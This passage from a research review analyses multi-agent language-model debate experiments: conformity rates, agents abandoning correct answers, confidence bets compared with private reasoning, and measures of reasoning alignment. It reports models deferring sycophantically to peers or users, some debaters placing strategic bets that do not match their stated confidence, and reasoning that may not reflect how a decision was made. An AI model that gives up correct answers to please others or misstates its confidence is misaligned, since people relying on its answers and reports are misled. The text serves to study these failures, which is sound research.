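| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 46.5% | 67.6% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% | 81.7% | 90.1% |
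| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% | 64.0% | 79.6% |

On GSM-Hard, the debating Qwen team was more than twice as accurate as the single Qwen agent. The self-correcting team did slightly better than the debating team without any communication between agents, so the benefit came from having ten votes and several attempts. Self-correction beat debate in all six rows and used a third to a half as many tokens, though the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Qwen was tested on 1,017 GSM-Hard questions, but every other row comes from three runs over the same 100 questions, so each small gap is weak evidence on its own.

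The agreement figures are better evidence of how peers affect agents. In all four Qwen and Llama rows, debating teams agreed more than self-correcting teams, by between 8 and 21 points. Unrelated text did not raise agreement. Qwen's agreement on GSM-Hard was 71.4% with unrelated text and 73.0% with self-correction. The prompts with unrelated text were somewhat shorter than the debate prompts, but the content of the peers' replies seems very likely to have caused the increase in agreement. Accuracy did not rise with agreement, so a team's unanimity was a less reliable sign of a correct answer after debate than before.

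On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents that each read only two peers adopted the most common answer from the previous round 69.4% of the time, nearly as often as agents that read all nine (73.4%). Debate never outperformed self-correction, whether agents had two, four or nine peers.

### Three ways to lose a correct answer

Bertalanič and Fortuna divide the failures into three routes. In one, which they call sycophantic conformity, agents adopt the most common answer without checking it. The adoption rate reached 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. Their main definition does not specify whether an agent that already held the most common answer counts as adopting it. If such an agent counts, a high rate is likely in any team that mostly agrees.

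Agents may also change their answers through contextual fragility, in which extra text in the prompt disrupts reasoning that had been sound. Ministral is the clearest case. In debates on GSM-Hard, Ministral agents abandoned correct answers 70.0% of the time and corrected wrong ones only 10.7% of the time. They do not appear to have been deferring to their peers, since agreement among them fell and they adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time.

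The control with unrelated text supports that reading. Ministral's accuracy on GSM-Hard dropped from 48.3% under self-correction to 31.3% with unrelated reasoning in the prompt, and to 20.7% with its peers' reasoning about the problem. So about 60% of the total loss occurred even when the added text was unrelated to the question. The 70% abandonment rate can't be checked this way, because Bertalanič and Fortuna report abandonment rates only for debate. On MMLU-Hard, the same model gave up just 14.8% of its correct answers.

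The last route is consensus collapse, in which at least one agent has the correct answer but the team votes for a different one. On GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral agent was right on 53.0% of questions, while the team was right on 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. In the other rows, the gap ranged from 5.7 to 24.3 points. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap overstates how much knowledge was lost in the vote, because at least one of ten agents guessing at random among four options would be right 94% of the time.

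Bertalanič and Fortuna state that conformity was the strongest predictor of this gap, but in their own figures the gap tends to be smaller where the adoption rate is higher. Qwen on GSM-Hard had a high adoption rate, 73.4%, and the smallest gap, while Ministral had the lowest adoption rate and the largest gap. Over the six rows, the correlation between adoption rate and gap works out at about −0.6. Most of that comes from the single Ministral result, and without it there is hardly any relationship.

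They also report that Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and abandoned only 12.9% of correct ones, and infer that voting must have cancelled out the individual gains. But the two percentages apply to different numbers of agents. If 60 of 100 agents start out right, then at these rates about eight of them abandon a correct answer and about eight of the other 40 correct a wrong one. So there was probably little individual gain for voting to cancel out.

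### GPT-4o with and without peers

Hao and colleagues came closest to measuring all three causes in one experiment. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions alone and disagreed on about a fifth of them. The second round used 1,040 of these disputed questions, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. In separate calls, each agent revised the same first answer under three conditions, with the same instruction to reconsider. In the first condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In the second, it also saw its peers' answers, and in the third, it saw their reasoning as well.

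Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they saw no peer information, 46.9% when they saw only their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. A researcher who had run only the full debate would have seen about half the answers change and might well have attributed every change to peer influence.

Hao and colleagues then classified each pair by the least information that was enough to change the answer.

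| What the agent did | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held firm alone, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing bare answers | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held firm in both cases, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing reasons | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
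| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% | – | – | – |

The second row, labelled "strict conformity" in the paper, contains 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs that were stable when the agent reconsidered alone. The rates were almost the same on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. There, 39.2% of pairs changed when the agent reconsidered alone, and 29.2% of the stable pairs then changed to a peer's answer.

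The third row gives little evidence that agents learn from arguments. Agents that changed their answers only after seeing reasons went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right. That difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that good arguments did better than bad ones. The row leaves out agents that had already changed their answers after seeing bare answers, so it may understate what the reasons contributed.

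Across all the disputed pairs, accuracy rose from 36.9% at the start to 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone, 44.5% when they saw only their peers' answers and 45.9% when they also saw the reasoning. Of the nine-point improvement, 5.3 points came without input from peers, 2.3 came with the peers' answers and 1.4 with their reasoning.

The same data provide the comparison that is missing for Ministral. GPT-4o agents began with the correct answer in 1,918 of the disputed pairs. When they reconsidered alone, they abandoned it in 452 (23.6%). When they saw only their peers' answers, they switched to a peer's wrong answer in 501 (26.1%), and in some others they may have switched to a wrong answer that nobody had given. Much of the loss that a reader of a debate transcript would attribute to peers would therefore have happened without them. Peers did partly change which agents gave up a correct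 answer, since 295 of the 501 cases involved agents that had kept it when reconsidering alone.

### How firm the classification is

Each of these labels depends on a single call per condition, and GPT-4o's answers vary from call to call even at a temperature of zero. When Hao and colleagues asked it the same GPQA questions three times, with identical prompts and no peers, 22.4% of the pairs of responses disagreed. An agent that kept its answer in one call might have changed it in another. Some of the 960 cases of strict conformity are therefore probably due to random variation rather than peer influence, and a second self-reflection call would have shown how many.

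Hao and colleagues also point out the opposite error: an agent that happened to change its answer when alone can't be counted as a conformist, even if its peers would have swayed it. The rise in the overall rate of change, from 37.0% to 46.9%, avoids both errors and suggests that peers' bare answers caused a net increase of about ten percentage points. It doesn't reveal any cases in which peers persuaded an unstable agent to keep its answer.

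Peers can clearly cause an agent to change its answer. In the constructed groups described earlier, the agents started from the same wrong answers each time and saw no reasons for their peers' answers, yet accuracy rose steeply with the number of correct peers. Instability was the same in every version, so it can't explain the rise.

The wording of the control prompt also affects how many answers change. Across all 198 GPQA questions, including those on which the agents agreed, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A model may take an instruction to reconsider as a hint that it was wrong, much as Claude 1.3 did when a user asked if it was sure. If so, the control counts some deference to whoever wrote the prompt as instability.

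### Lone agents and correct peers

Hao and colleagues also offer evidence on why isolated agents give way. The next table includes only agents that kept their answers when they reconsidered alone, which should exclude many of the unsure ones. Harmful adoption is the share of correct agents that took a peer's wrong answer. Beneficial adoption is the share of wrong agents that took a peer's correct answer, among those with at least one correct peer.

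| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Harmful, bare answers | Beneficial, bare answers | Harmful, with reasons | Beneficial, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of four | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| One | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Two | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| Three | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

The pattern that Wynn and colleagues found persists. Peer support strongly affects whether an agent keeps its answer, and the uncertainty seen when an agent retries once alone does not account for this effect. Agents with no peer support were even more likely to change their answers when they read their peers' reasons. Of the 98 such agents that were correct, nearly all adopted a wrong answer after seeing the arguments for it.

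Beneficial adoption was higher than harmful adoption in every row except the first, which covers lone agents. This explains the overall advantage described earlier. A lone correct agent has four wrong peers, and adopting any of their answers counts as harmful. A lone wrong agent may have just one correct peer, whose answer it must adopt for the change to count as beneficial. The reversal therefore does not necessarily mean that lone agents find wrong arguments more convincing. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, there were at least as many beneficial adoptions as harmful ones, but the difference was statistically clear only for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro.

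### Better agents without a better vote

Peers improved individual answers but not the group's vote. As described earlier, the vote was right equally often whether agents had read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Both votes did about one percentage point better than a vote on the first answers, which was right 76.22% of the time, but exchanging reasoning used 57% more tokens.

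The two measures can diverge because a vote needs only a majority. Suppose three of five agents are right and they persuade the other two. Individual accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority vote was already correct. If one of three correct agents switches to a wrong answer on another question, individual accuracy falls by only 20 points, but the vote becomes wrong. Across the two questions, average individual accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, while the number of correct votes falls from two to one.

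### Why the results seem to conflict

Ministral's 70% and GPT-4o's 29.3% measure different things, so they don't show that Ministral is more than twice as deferential. Ministral's figure is the share of correct answers that changed to any wrong answer, whatever the cause. GPT-4o's is the share of stable answers, right or wrong, that changed to a peer's answer.

The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of model. In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o had first answered correctly, and showed it three anonymous peers with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in only 5.05% of these cases, whereas stable correct agents with one supporter took a wrong answer 41.6% of the time on the disputed questions. At least 85% of the 14,055 cases must come from questions on which all five copies had originally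 agreed, and a model that gets a question right every time is hard to persuade to change its answer. The high rates of conformity apply to the minority of questions on which the copies were already divided.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports another figure that should be read with the same care. It used small models as judges to decide whether a student model's solution was correct. Three copies of Qwen3-4B gave verdicts, then criticized one another's and revised their own for up to five rounds. When the copies disagreed at first, incorrect peers swayed a correct agent in 35–40% of cases. This rate is striking because the prompt included the reference answer, so the agents could have checked against it.

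However, the study by Laddha and colleagues had no self-reflection control, and two of the three copies of the model ran at temperatures that make verdicts vary between attempts. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that this added random reversals. They do not report how often a correct agent persuaded an incorrect one. Accuracy was 87.04% after debate and 87.81% when the same model judged alone, so either the copies rarely disagreed at first or beneficial switches offset most of the harmful ones.

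Differences in ability explain some of the remaining conflict. The 7-to-8-billion-parameter models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams usually did worse with peers than without, while GPT-4o's vote was no better or worse with peers. In Wynn and colleagues' groups, debate hurt Llama and Mistral far more than GPT-4o-mini. A weaker model may be less able to check an argument, or a long prompt may confuse it more. Differences in set-up could also have made peers more harmful to the small models. Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, which could remove the step that proves an answer, and listed the most confident peers first.

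Neither of the two studies with a self-reflection control found that reading peers' responses made a team of identical models more accurate than letting its members reconsider alone, which fits the martingale result. The studies disagree only on whether peers do harm. Peers often harmed small models on hard questions, while for GPT-4o the gains and losses cancelled out. Wynn and colleagues' results show that mixed groups can gain or lose from the whole procedure, but they don't show how much of that effect the peers caused.

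### How much models differ

Hao and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Pro experiment with two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, which disagreed among themselves on far fewer questions. The two right-hand columns show adoption rates for stable agents, calculated from the published counts.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed questions used | 1,040 | 141 | 337 |
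| Answers that changed with no peer | 36.98% | 11.91% | 74.07% |
| Stable agents that adopted a peer's bare answer | 29.3% | 21.9% | 38.7% |
| The same adoptions as a share of all pairs | 18.5% | 19.3% | 10.0% |
| Harmful and beneficial adoptions | 295 and 349 | 39 and 40 | 37 and 39 |

Qwen3-Plus is the most conformist of the three models when conformity is measured among the answers it kept after reconsidering alone, but the least when measured among all its answers, because it kept so few. It changed its answer 47.8% of the time when it could see its peers' answers, compared with 74.1% alone. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers narrowed the range of responses from a very unstable model. In an ordinary debate, a reader would see nearly half of Qwen3-Plus's answers change and suspect strong peer pressure, even though the peers on balance made it change less.

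DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by contrast, rarely changed its answer when working alone, and conformity accounted for more of its switches than instability did. Agreeableness could therefore explain more of the switching in a model like this.

These are the newest models in the four sets of experiments, which include none of the leading models of 2026. The tests of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 described earlier used a single suggestion from a user or another source rather than several rounds of debate among peers. Newer models may well change their answers less often on their own. If so, peers would cause a larger share of their switches, even if these models deferred to peers no more than GPT-4o did.

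## Whether stated confidence and agreement match the reasoning shown

People who rely on a debate among models often look only at the answer most agents gave, how many agreed, and how confident they said they were. Even a unanimous answer with 90% stated confidence may not be trustworthy, because copies of a model share mistakes and debaters overrate their chances of winning. The agents' written reasoning offers a further check. If a debater's private notes express doubt but its bet on winning is high, something went wrong when it chose the number. If the notes are as optimistic as the bet, its whole written assessment of the debate was too favorable.

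### Private reasoning compared with bets

Prasad and Nguyen gave the bets and the debaters' private explanations of them to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had also been one of the ten debaters. Gemini estimated how much confidence each explanation expressed and classified the bet as matching, exceeding or falling short of that estimate. It also recorded the size of any gap and whether the explanation contained a number, such as a 60–65% chance of winning.

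| | Copies of one model | Copies, told the odds are even | Copies, with public bets | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet matched the reasoning | 86.1% | 83.5% | 86.2% | 94.4% |
| Bet was higher | 11.6% | 11.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% |
| Bet was lower | 2.3% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Mismatches when the explanation had a number | 17.6% | 15.9% | 20.4% | 9.4% |
| Mismatches when it had none | 9.9% | 16.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |

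The matches between bets and reasoning are more informative about overconfidence than the mismatches Prasad and Nguyen emphasize. The match was closest in debates between different models, where the bets were highest and only 3.1% of them exceeded the confidence shown in the reasoning. Even if each of those was 30 points too high, they would have raised the average bet by only about one point, and the average was 23 to 33 points above 50. In debates between copies of one model, the average was 14 to 25 points too high. An excess of 20 points in every bet that exceeded the reasoning would explain just over two of those points. The debaters' explanations were therefore overconfident too, and a careless choice of number cannot account for much of the problem.

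This conclusion relies on a single grader whose labels are not entirely consistent. In the debates between different models, it labelled 94.4% of bets as aligned but found no gap in just 77.1%, so it must have labelled many bets with small gaps as aligned. If only gaps of more than ten points count as mismatches, they occur in 3.4% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the condition.

Prasad and Nguyen also left out all bets of 10 or less. This would exclude a debater that thought its chances were about even but bet nothing, a clear case of betting less than its reasoning supported. The analysis therefore probably understates how often bets were too low, which makes the finding that most mismatches were bets that were too high less certain. Even without these small bets, in debates between different models where the explanation contained a number, bets were too low more often than too high (6.5%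 versus 2.9%).

### Why a bet might not match

A debater may bet strategically, choosing a number to influence the opponent or the payout. It may also translate loosely between words and numbers, since "I have the stronger case" could mean a 55% or an 80% chance of winning. Or its reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that the text does not reflect what produced the bet.

Prasad and Nguyen give two examples of strategic betting, and one is unconvincing. After its closing speech, a debater wrote that the contest was very close and that it had a slightly better chance than its opponent. It decided to "risk a bit more than 50 in order to show how confident I am". A debater that thinks it is slightly ahead should bet slightly more than 50, yet Prasad and Nguyen take this as a bet above its real confidence. In their other, much clearer example, a debater expected its copy to bet a lot and decided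 to bet the maximum for a larger payout.

Strategic betting therefore occurs, but its frequency is unknown because Prasad and Nguyen do not report how often the grader flagged it. The public bets again provide an indirect test of bluffing. Bets exceeded the confidence shown in the reasoning slightly less often in public (10.3%) than in private (11.6%).

When explanations contained a number, mismatches were somewhat more common among public bets than private ones, at 20.4% against 17.6%. Each condition had at most 360 bets, and fewer than half of the public ones had a number in the explanation, so the margin of error on this difference is eight or nine points. Prasad and Nguyen also found far more mismatches among public bets when the explanation contained a number than when it did not, and they suggest that visibility led debaters to adjust their bets. But private bets between copies show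 a similar gap, 17.6% against 9.9%. A simpler explanation is that a grader notices a mismatch more easily when it has two numbers to compare.

Loose translation can be partly ruled out in the same way. When an explanation gives only words, neither the grader nor a human reader can tell a real mismatch from a different understanding of "likely". An explicit number removes most of that ambiguity, so the mismatches in explanations with a number, between 9.4% and 20.4%, are the best evidence of another cause. They do not show whether that cause was strategy or unfaithful reasoning, because both produce one number in the explanation and another in the bet.

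### What a match says about faithfulness

Prasad and Nguyen take the mismatches as a sign that models write their reasoning to justify a decision already made. But a model that did this could easily write an explanation that fit its bet. If it always bet 75 out of habit and then argued for 75, the grader would find a match every time. Reasoning can therefore match the bets at a high rate and still be completely unfaithful. A mismatch can also come from a faithful debater that explains why it is betting more than its chances justify.

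Testing faithfulness requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers have done this by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the altered part. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) reviews such work and cites a 2025 study in which Afolabi and colleagues found that the steps models wrote in medical reasoning often did not drive their answers.

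That finding concerns single models answering questions, so it is a reason for caution about debaters' scratchpads but does not measure them. The same method would work on bets. An experimenter could delete the passage where a debater admits its opponent made a strong point, then have the model bet again. If the admission had influenced the original bet, the new one should be higher.

### Token probability and the quality of reasoning

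Another possible signal is the token probability of a debater's argument. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested whether this predicts reasoning quality in debates about how to score an essay. One GPT-4o-mini agent, the Constructor, argued for a range of scores and cited evidence from the essay. Another, the Auditor, looked for weaknesses in that case and had to support its criticisms with its own evidence. Only a third agent, the Synthesizer, could give a final score, which it did after reading the exchange. The analysis covers only the two debaters.

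For each response, Keramati and colleagues recorded the probability of every token and computed many summary statistics, including the average, variability and trend, over the whole text or just its beginning or end. GPT-5-mini separately rated the response from 1 to 3 on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence. It also flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence, major contradictions or a debater departing from its role.

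They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well token probability detected these failures. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed response has a lower token probability than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Suppose three sound responses have average token probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, and two failed ones have 0.80 and 0.60. Of the six pairs of one sound and one failed response, the failed one has the lower probability in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

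The AUROC was 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor, which means the measure would rank more than a third of such pairs incorrectly for the Auditor. Token probability also correlated less strongly with the judge's ratings of the Auditor (0.18 on average) than of the Constructor (0.34).

Keramati and colleagues suggest that supporting a score follows a fairly predictable path, while a critic can choose from many objections. Consistent with this, the Auditor's tokens were about five percentage points less probable than the Constructor's through the middle of the responses. If this is right, a low probability in the critic's text may only mean that the critic had several good points to make. Token probability would then be the weakest signal for the agent whose job is to stop the group from accepting a bad argument.

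Both AUROC values are probably too high. Keramati and colleagues tried many summaries of the probabilities, picked the strongest result for each of two sets of essays, and averaged the two. This favors summaries that did well by luck. They propose extending the work to math and factual questions but have so far reported results only for essay scoring with one judge model. They don't report whether the Synthesizer's scores were right, so despite the paper's title, the results do not show how often confident reasoning led to a wrong decision.

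In a companion paper, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) identify the first few tokens of a response as particularly informative about the judge's scores. This raises a further doubt about what the probabilities measure. A debater has hardly argued anything in those first tokens, so the signal may come from how clear the essay or the task is, with the later steps of the argument adding little.

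### How to measure whether agents agree for the same reasons

Agreement raises a similar problem, because agents can give the same answer for incompatible reasons. Wang and Yang illustrate this with three agents that all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat. One says it stimulates a receptor that speeds up the heart, another that it blocks a receptor that slows the heart, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. Only the second explanation is correct. A user who sees three votes for atropine would not know that two agents had the pharmacology wrong.

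To look for such cases, Wang and Yang ran groups of three agents on medical questions and considered only the agents that had voted for the majority answer. They split each agent's reasoning into steps and compared every step $s$ of one agent with every step $t$ of another:

$$\text{align}(s,t) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the probability of contradiction exceeds } 0.7 \\ \cos(\mathbf{e}_s, \mathbf{e}_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

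A small language model estimates the probability of contradiction. The vectors $\mathbf{e}_s$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$ represent the meaning of the steps, and their cosine approaches 1 when the meanings are similar. Each step receives the score of its best match in the other agent's reasoning. The score for a pair of agents is the average of these scores in both directions.

Suppose agent A's first step scores 0.9 with agent B's first step and 0.6 with B's second. A's second step scores 0.5 with B's first and contradicts B's second. The best matches are 0.9 and 0.5 for A's steps and 0.9 and 0.6 for B's, so the two agents' average score is 0.725. The contradiction does not affect the score because each of the conflicting steps has a better match elsewhere. To avoid missing conflicts altogether, Wang and Yang also report a contradiction rate, described as the share of matched steps that contradict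 each other.

### What happened to the reasoning during debate

The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 72B on 500 questions from MedQA, which has four options per question, and 499 from MedThink-Bench, which has up to ten. The agents debated for one round, while a separate group only voted. The table also includes a version in which agents had to name the medical fact behind each claim and say whether they agreed with specific claims by their peers.

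| | MedQA: similarity | MedQA: contradictions | MedThink-Bench: similarity | MedThink-Bench: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vote, no debate | 0.801 | 10.8% | 0.801 | 16.1% |
| Before ordinary debate | 0.801 | 10.4% | 0.801 | 14.4% |
| After ordinary debate | 0.787 | 3.5% | 0.769 | 5.4% |
| After debate with named facts | 0.912 | 9.8% | 0.914 | 12.7% |

After ordinary debate, agents that agreed on an answer contradicted one another less, but their reasoning had become less similar. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. Overall alignment was lower than in the separate vote by a negligible 0.08 standard deviations on MedQA, by 0.30 on MedThink-Bench, and by 1.32 when Llama 3.3 70B answered 100 of the same questions.

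Part of the fall in contradictions comes from excluding some questions, because the measure needs at least two agents with the same answer. On MedQA, no two Qwen agents agreed on 15.2% of questions after debate, compared with 0.4% before. The excluded questions were probably harder than average, which would leave an easier set with fewer contradictions. When Wang and Yang made the worst-case assumption about the excluded questions, the contradiction rate was higher after debate than in the separate vote. The small loss of overall alignment did not depend on that assumption.

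The prompts may explain some of the loss. The first-round instructions were to think step by step. The revision instructions were to use the other responses as additional information and give an answer, with no repeated request for reasoning. An agent that replied with a brief justification would have followed the revision instructions, but its response would match the others less well. In the version with named facts, the instructions required explicit reasons in both rounds.

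Experts had also listed the main reasoning steps for each MedThink-Bench question. The agents covered 88.8% of these steps in the separate vote and 80.2% after ordinary debate. The drop could mean that the agents lost knowledge during the discussion, or that they did not repeat reasoning they had already written out.

### Types of misalignment

Wang and Yang then used fixed rules to sort each test's 50 least aligned cases in which the group had still reached the correct answer.

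| Type | MedQA | MedThink-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary reasoning: different paths that do not conflict | 23 | 18 |
| Sycophantic convergence: an agent adopts the majority answer without giving any reasoning | 11 | 15 |
| Granularity mismatch: one agent gives more than twice as many steps as another | 12 | 15 |
| Contradictory premises: agents rely on conflicting facts | 2 | 1 |
| Different terms for the same concept | 2 | 1 |

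The atropine example belongs to the fourth type, which accounts for three of the 100 cases. Conflicting reasons for the same correct answer therefore seem rare, at least as far as this measure can detect them. They may be more common for wrong answers, which were not sorted.

Wang and Yang classify complementary reasoning as a severe failure, which is questionable. In Du and colleagues' comparison with an exam, agreement between two solutions is reassuring because the methods differ. Two doctors who reach the same diagnosis from a blood test and a scan give better evidence than two who read the same blood test. High similarity between agents' reasoning could equally mean that one had copied another.

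The label "sycophantic convergence" also goes beyond the data. These agents gave an answer with no usable reasoning steps, which could result from eagerness to agree or from a revision prompt that asks only for an answer. Testing the same agents with a prompt that asks again for step-by-step reasoning, and changes nothing else, would give much better evidence about which explanation is right.

Human ratings suggest that most of the misalignment was mild. Three annotators with medical training rated 50 pairs of responses from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4 ("substantially aligned") even for the third of pairs with the lowest alignment scores. The measure also detects serious disagreement poorly. Pairs of agents that gave different answers scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, much like pairs that agreed, although GPT-4o rated the disagreeing pairs' reasoning at only 2 or 3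 out of 5. Medical arguments about the same patient share a lot of vocabulary even when their conclusions differ.

Better alignment did not make the answers more accurate either. Requiring named facts raised similarity well above its level before the debate, but accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower than in the separate vote on both tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. Contradictory premises became more common among the least aligned cases, rising to 12 and 15 of 50. Wang and Yang's explanation, that vaguer text had hidden these conflicts, is plausible. An observer may therefore learn more from a debate with more visible contradictions.

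### Debates without a right answer

Many questions people might give a group of agents have no answer key, so consensus or a model judge's rating may be the only available sign of quality. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these signs reveal about quality. In the city-planning debates, agents represented groups such as public agencies and private industry, based on interviews from Miami. In the political debates, they played US senators and other political figures. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each agent stated its position on a five-point scale and could revise it until all agreed or five rounds had passed.

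People then compared 60 pairs of debates on each subject and chose the debate with the better discussion from each pair. Pitre and colleagues checked how often each sign matched their choice, with 50% expected by chance. They also ran debates on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, where they could correlate the signs with correct answers. The ranges below cover the three models and mixed groups.

| Sign of quality | Matched people's choice, city planning | Matched people's choice, politics | Correlation with a correct answer |
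|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% | 0.17–0.20 |
| Model judge | 58–63% | 56–60% | 0.35–0.39 |
| Measures of the discussion, combined | 72–75% | 70–74% | 0.52–0.57 |

Consensus identified the discussion that people preferred only slightly more often than chance would. With 60 pairs, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the consensus result is indistinguishable from chance and the model judge's is at best slightly better than chance.

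However, Pitre and colleagues had told the annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, and their own measures cover much the same qualities, so the better match is partly a result of those instructions. People asked which recommendation they would trust might have given more weight to agreement. The correlations with correct answers do not depend on the instructions, and they rank the signs in the same order.

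One of the measures, called balance, addresses premature consensus directly. It compares the largest fall in disagreement in any one round, $C_{\max}$, with the total fall over the debate, $C_{\text{total}}$:

$$\text{Balance} \approx \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds and $V$ counts how often disagreement switches between growing and shrinking. If the spread of positions falls steadily from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the largest fall in one round is a quarter of the total, so balance is 0.75. Balance is zero if the whole fall happens in one round. When Pitre and colleagues instructed agents to converge early, balance dropped by 76%, more than any other measure.

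The formula cannot distinguish a rushed consensus from one reached through a single good argument. In the gem debate described earlier, an agent could reasonably have adopted the correct total as soon as it read the calculation. This may be why accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose with balance up to a point, then leveled off or fell.

Responsiveness has a related weakness because, on multiple-choice questions, it rises when an agent switches to an answer that more of its peers support, which is also how a conformist behaves. Bertalanič and Fortuna counted nearly the same behavior as a failure. This framework separates persuasion from conformity by having a model judge score the reasoning in each message, so the process measures still rely on a model's ratings of argument quality. A judge that rates correct arguments highly would by itself produce some of the correlation with correct answers.

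The measures were most useful when most agents began with an incorrect answer. In those cases, debates with high process scores ended correctly 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. The high-scoring debates may also have had easier questions, since agents can explain a change of mind more convincingly on a question they can solve. Consensus is no help in these cases, because a group can end up unanimous whether it keeps its first mistake or corrects it.

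## Why models give way in some debates and hold firm in others

In peer debates, agents change correct answers to wrong ones, while in assigned-side debates they grow more confident despite the other side's arguments. A single cause of both failures would have to make models too responsive to opposition in the first setting and not responsive enough in the second. The settings also differ in several ways unrelated to the models.

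### What differs between the two kinds of debate

| | Peer debate | Assigned-side debate |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The agent's own first answer, which it may change | A side the experimenters assign, which it must keep |
| Instruction | Use the other agents' responses as advice | Win |
| Number reported, if any | How likely the answer is to be correct | How likely the debater is to win |
| Subject | Usually questions with an answer key | Policy motions, in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment |
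| Sign of failure | A correct answer disappears | The average bet is above 50 and rising |

Reported confidence in winning a debate can't be compared directly with reported confidence in an answer. A debater that has to defend a wrong answer can consistently give the answer a 10% chance of being right and itself a 75% chance of winning, if it rates its opponent as weak or the judge as easily misled. The rising bets that Prasad and Nguyen recorded therefore don't show that debaters came to believe in their motions, and comparing those bets with the confidence of agents in a peer debate can't show that an assigned side makes models surer. Two opponents also can't both become more likely to win, whereas two peers that settle on the same answer may both have good reason to be surer of it.

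Counting changes of position is no better, because an assigned-side debater isn't allowed to make any.

A peer's disagreement is also evidence when the peer chose its own answer, because it could have agreed. An opponent assigned to a side would have disagreed whatever the truth was, so only the quality of its arguments should count. A well-calibrated agent would therefore react less to disagreement itself in an assigned-side debate, and some of the difference in how readily models give way may be reasonable.

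What models are debating also affects how readily they give way. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open models by telling them that several peers unanimously held a different, wrong answer. The models abandoned their own correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions but on 71.0% of questions where they had to recall a fact without options. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), committees of two or three models discussed 50 questions from an opinion survey, and members changed position in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. They rarely moved even when the experimenters forced them to disagree. These agents were free to give way and mostly didn't, so debaters arguing about policy may hold firm partly because of the subject, as well as because they were assigned a side.

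### Advice with and without the model's own answer

Kumaran and colleagues found both stubbornness and oversensitivity in the same model, in an experiment without debate. They gave Gemma 3 12B a city and two possible latitudes, recorded its choice and confidence, then showed it the question again with a fictitious adviser's answer and asked for a final choice.

The second prompt varied in three ways. It either showed the model its own first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blanked out. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The model answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations. Experimenters can't hide a person's first answer in this way, because the person would remember it.

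When the model received no advice and could see its own answer, it never changed its mind, and its confidence rose by about 21 percentage points more than it should have. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. When the model received no advice and its answer was hidden, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated.

Opposing advice had the reverse effect. With its own answer hidden, the model switched 85.0% of the time, and its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule recommends. Supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues also estimated how sure the model had to be at first before it kept its answer more often than not:

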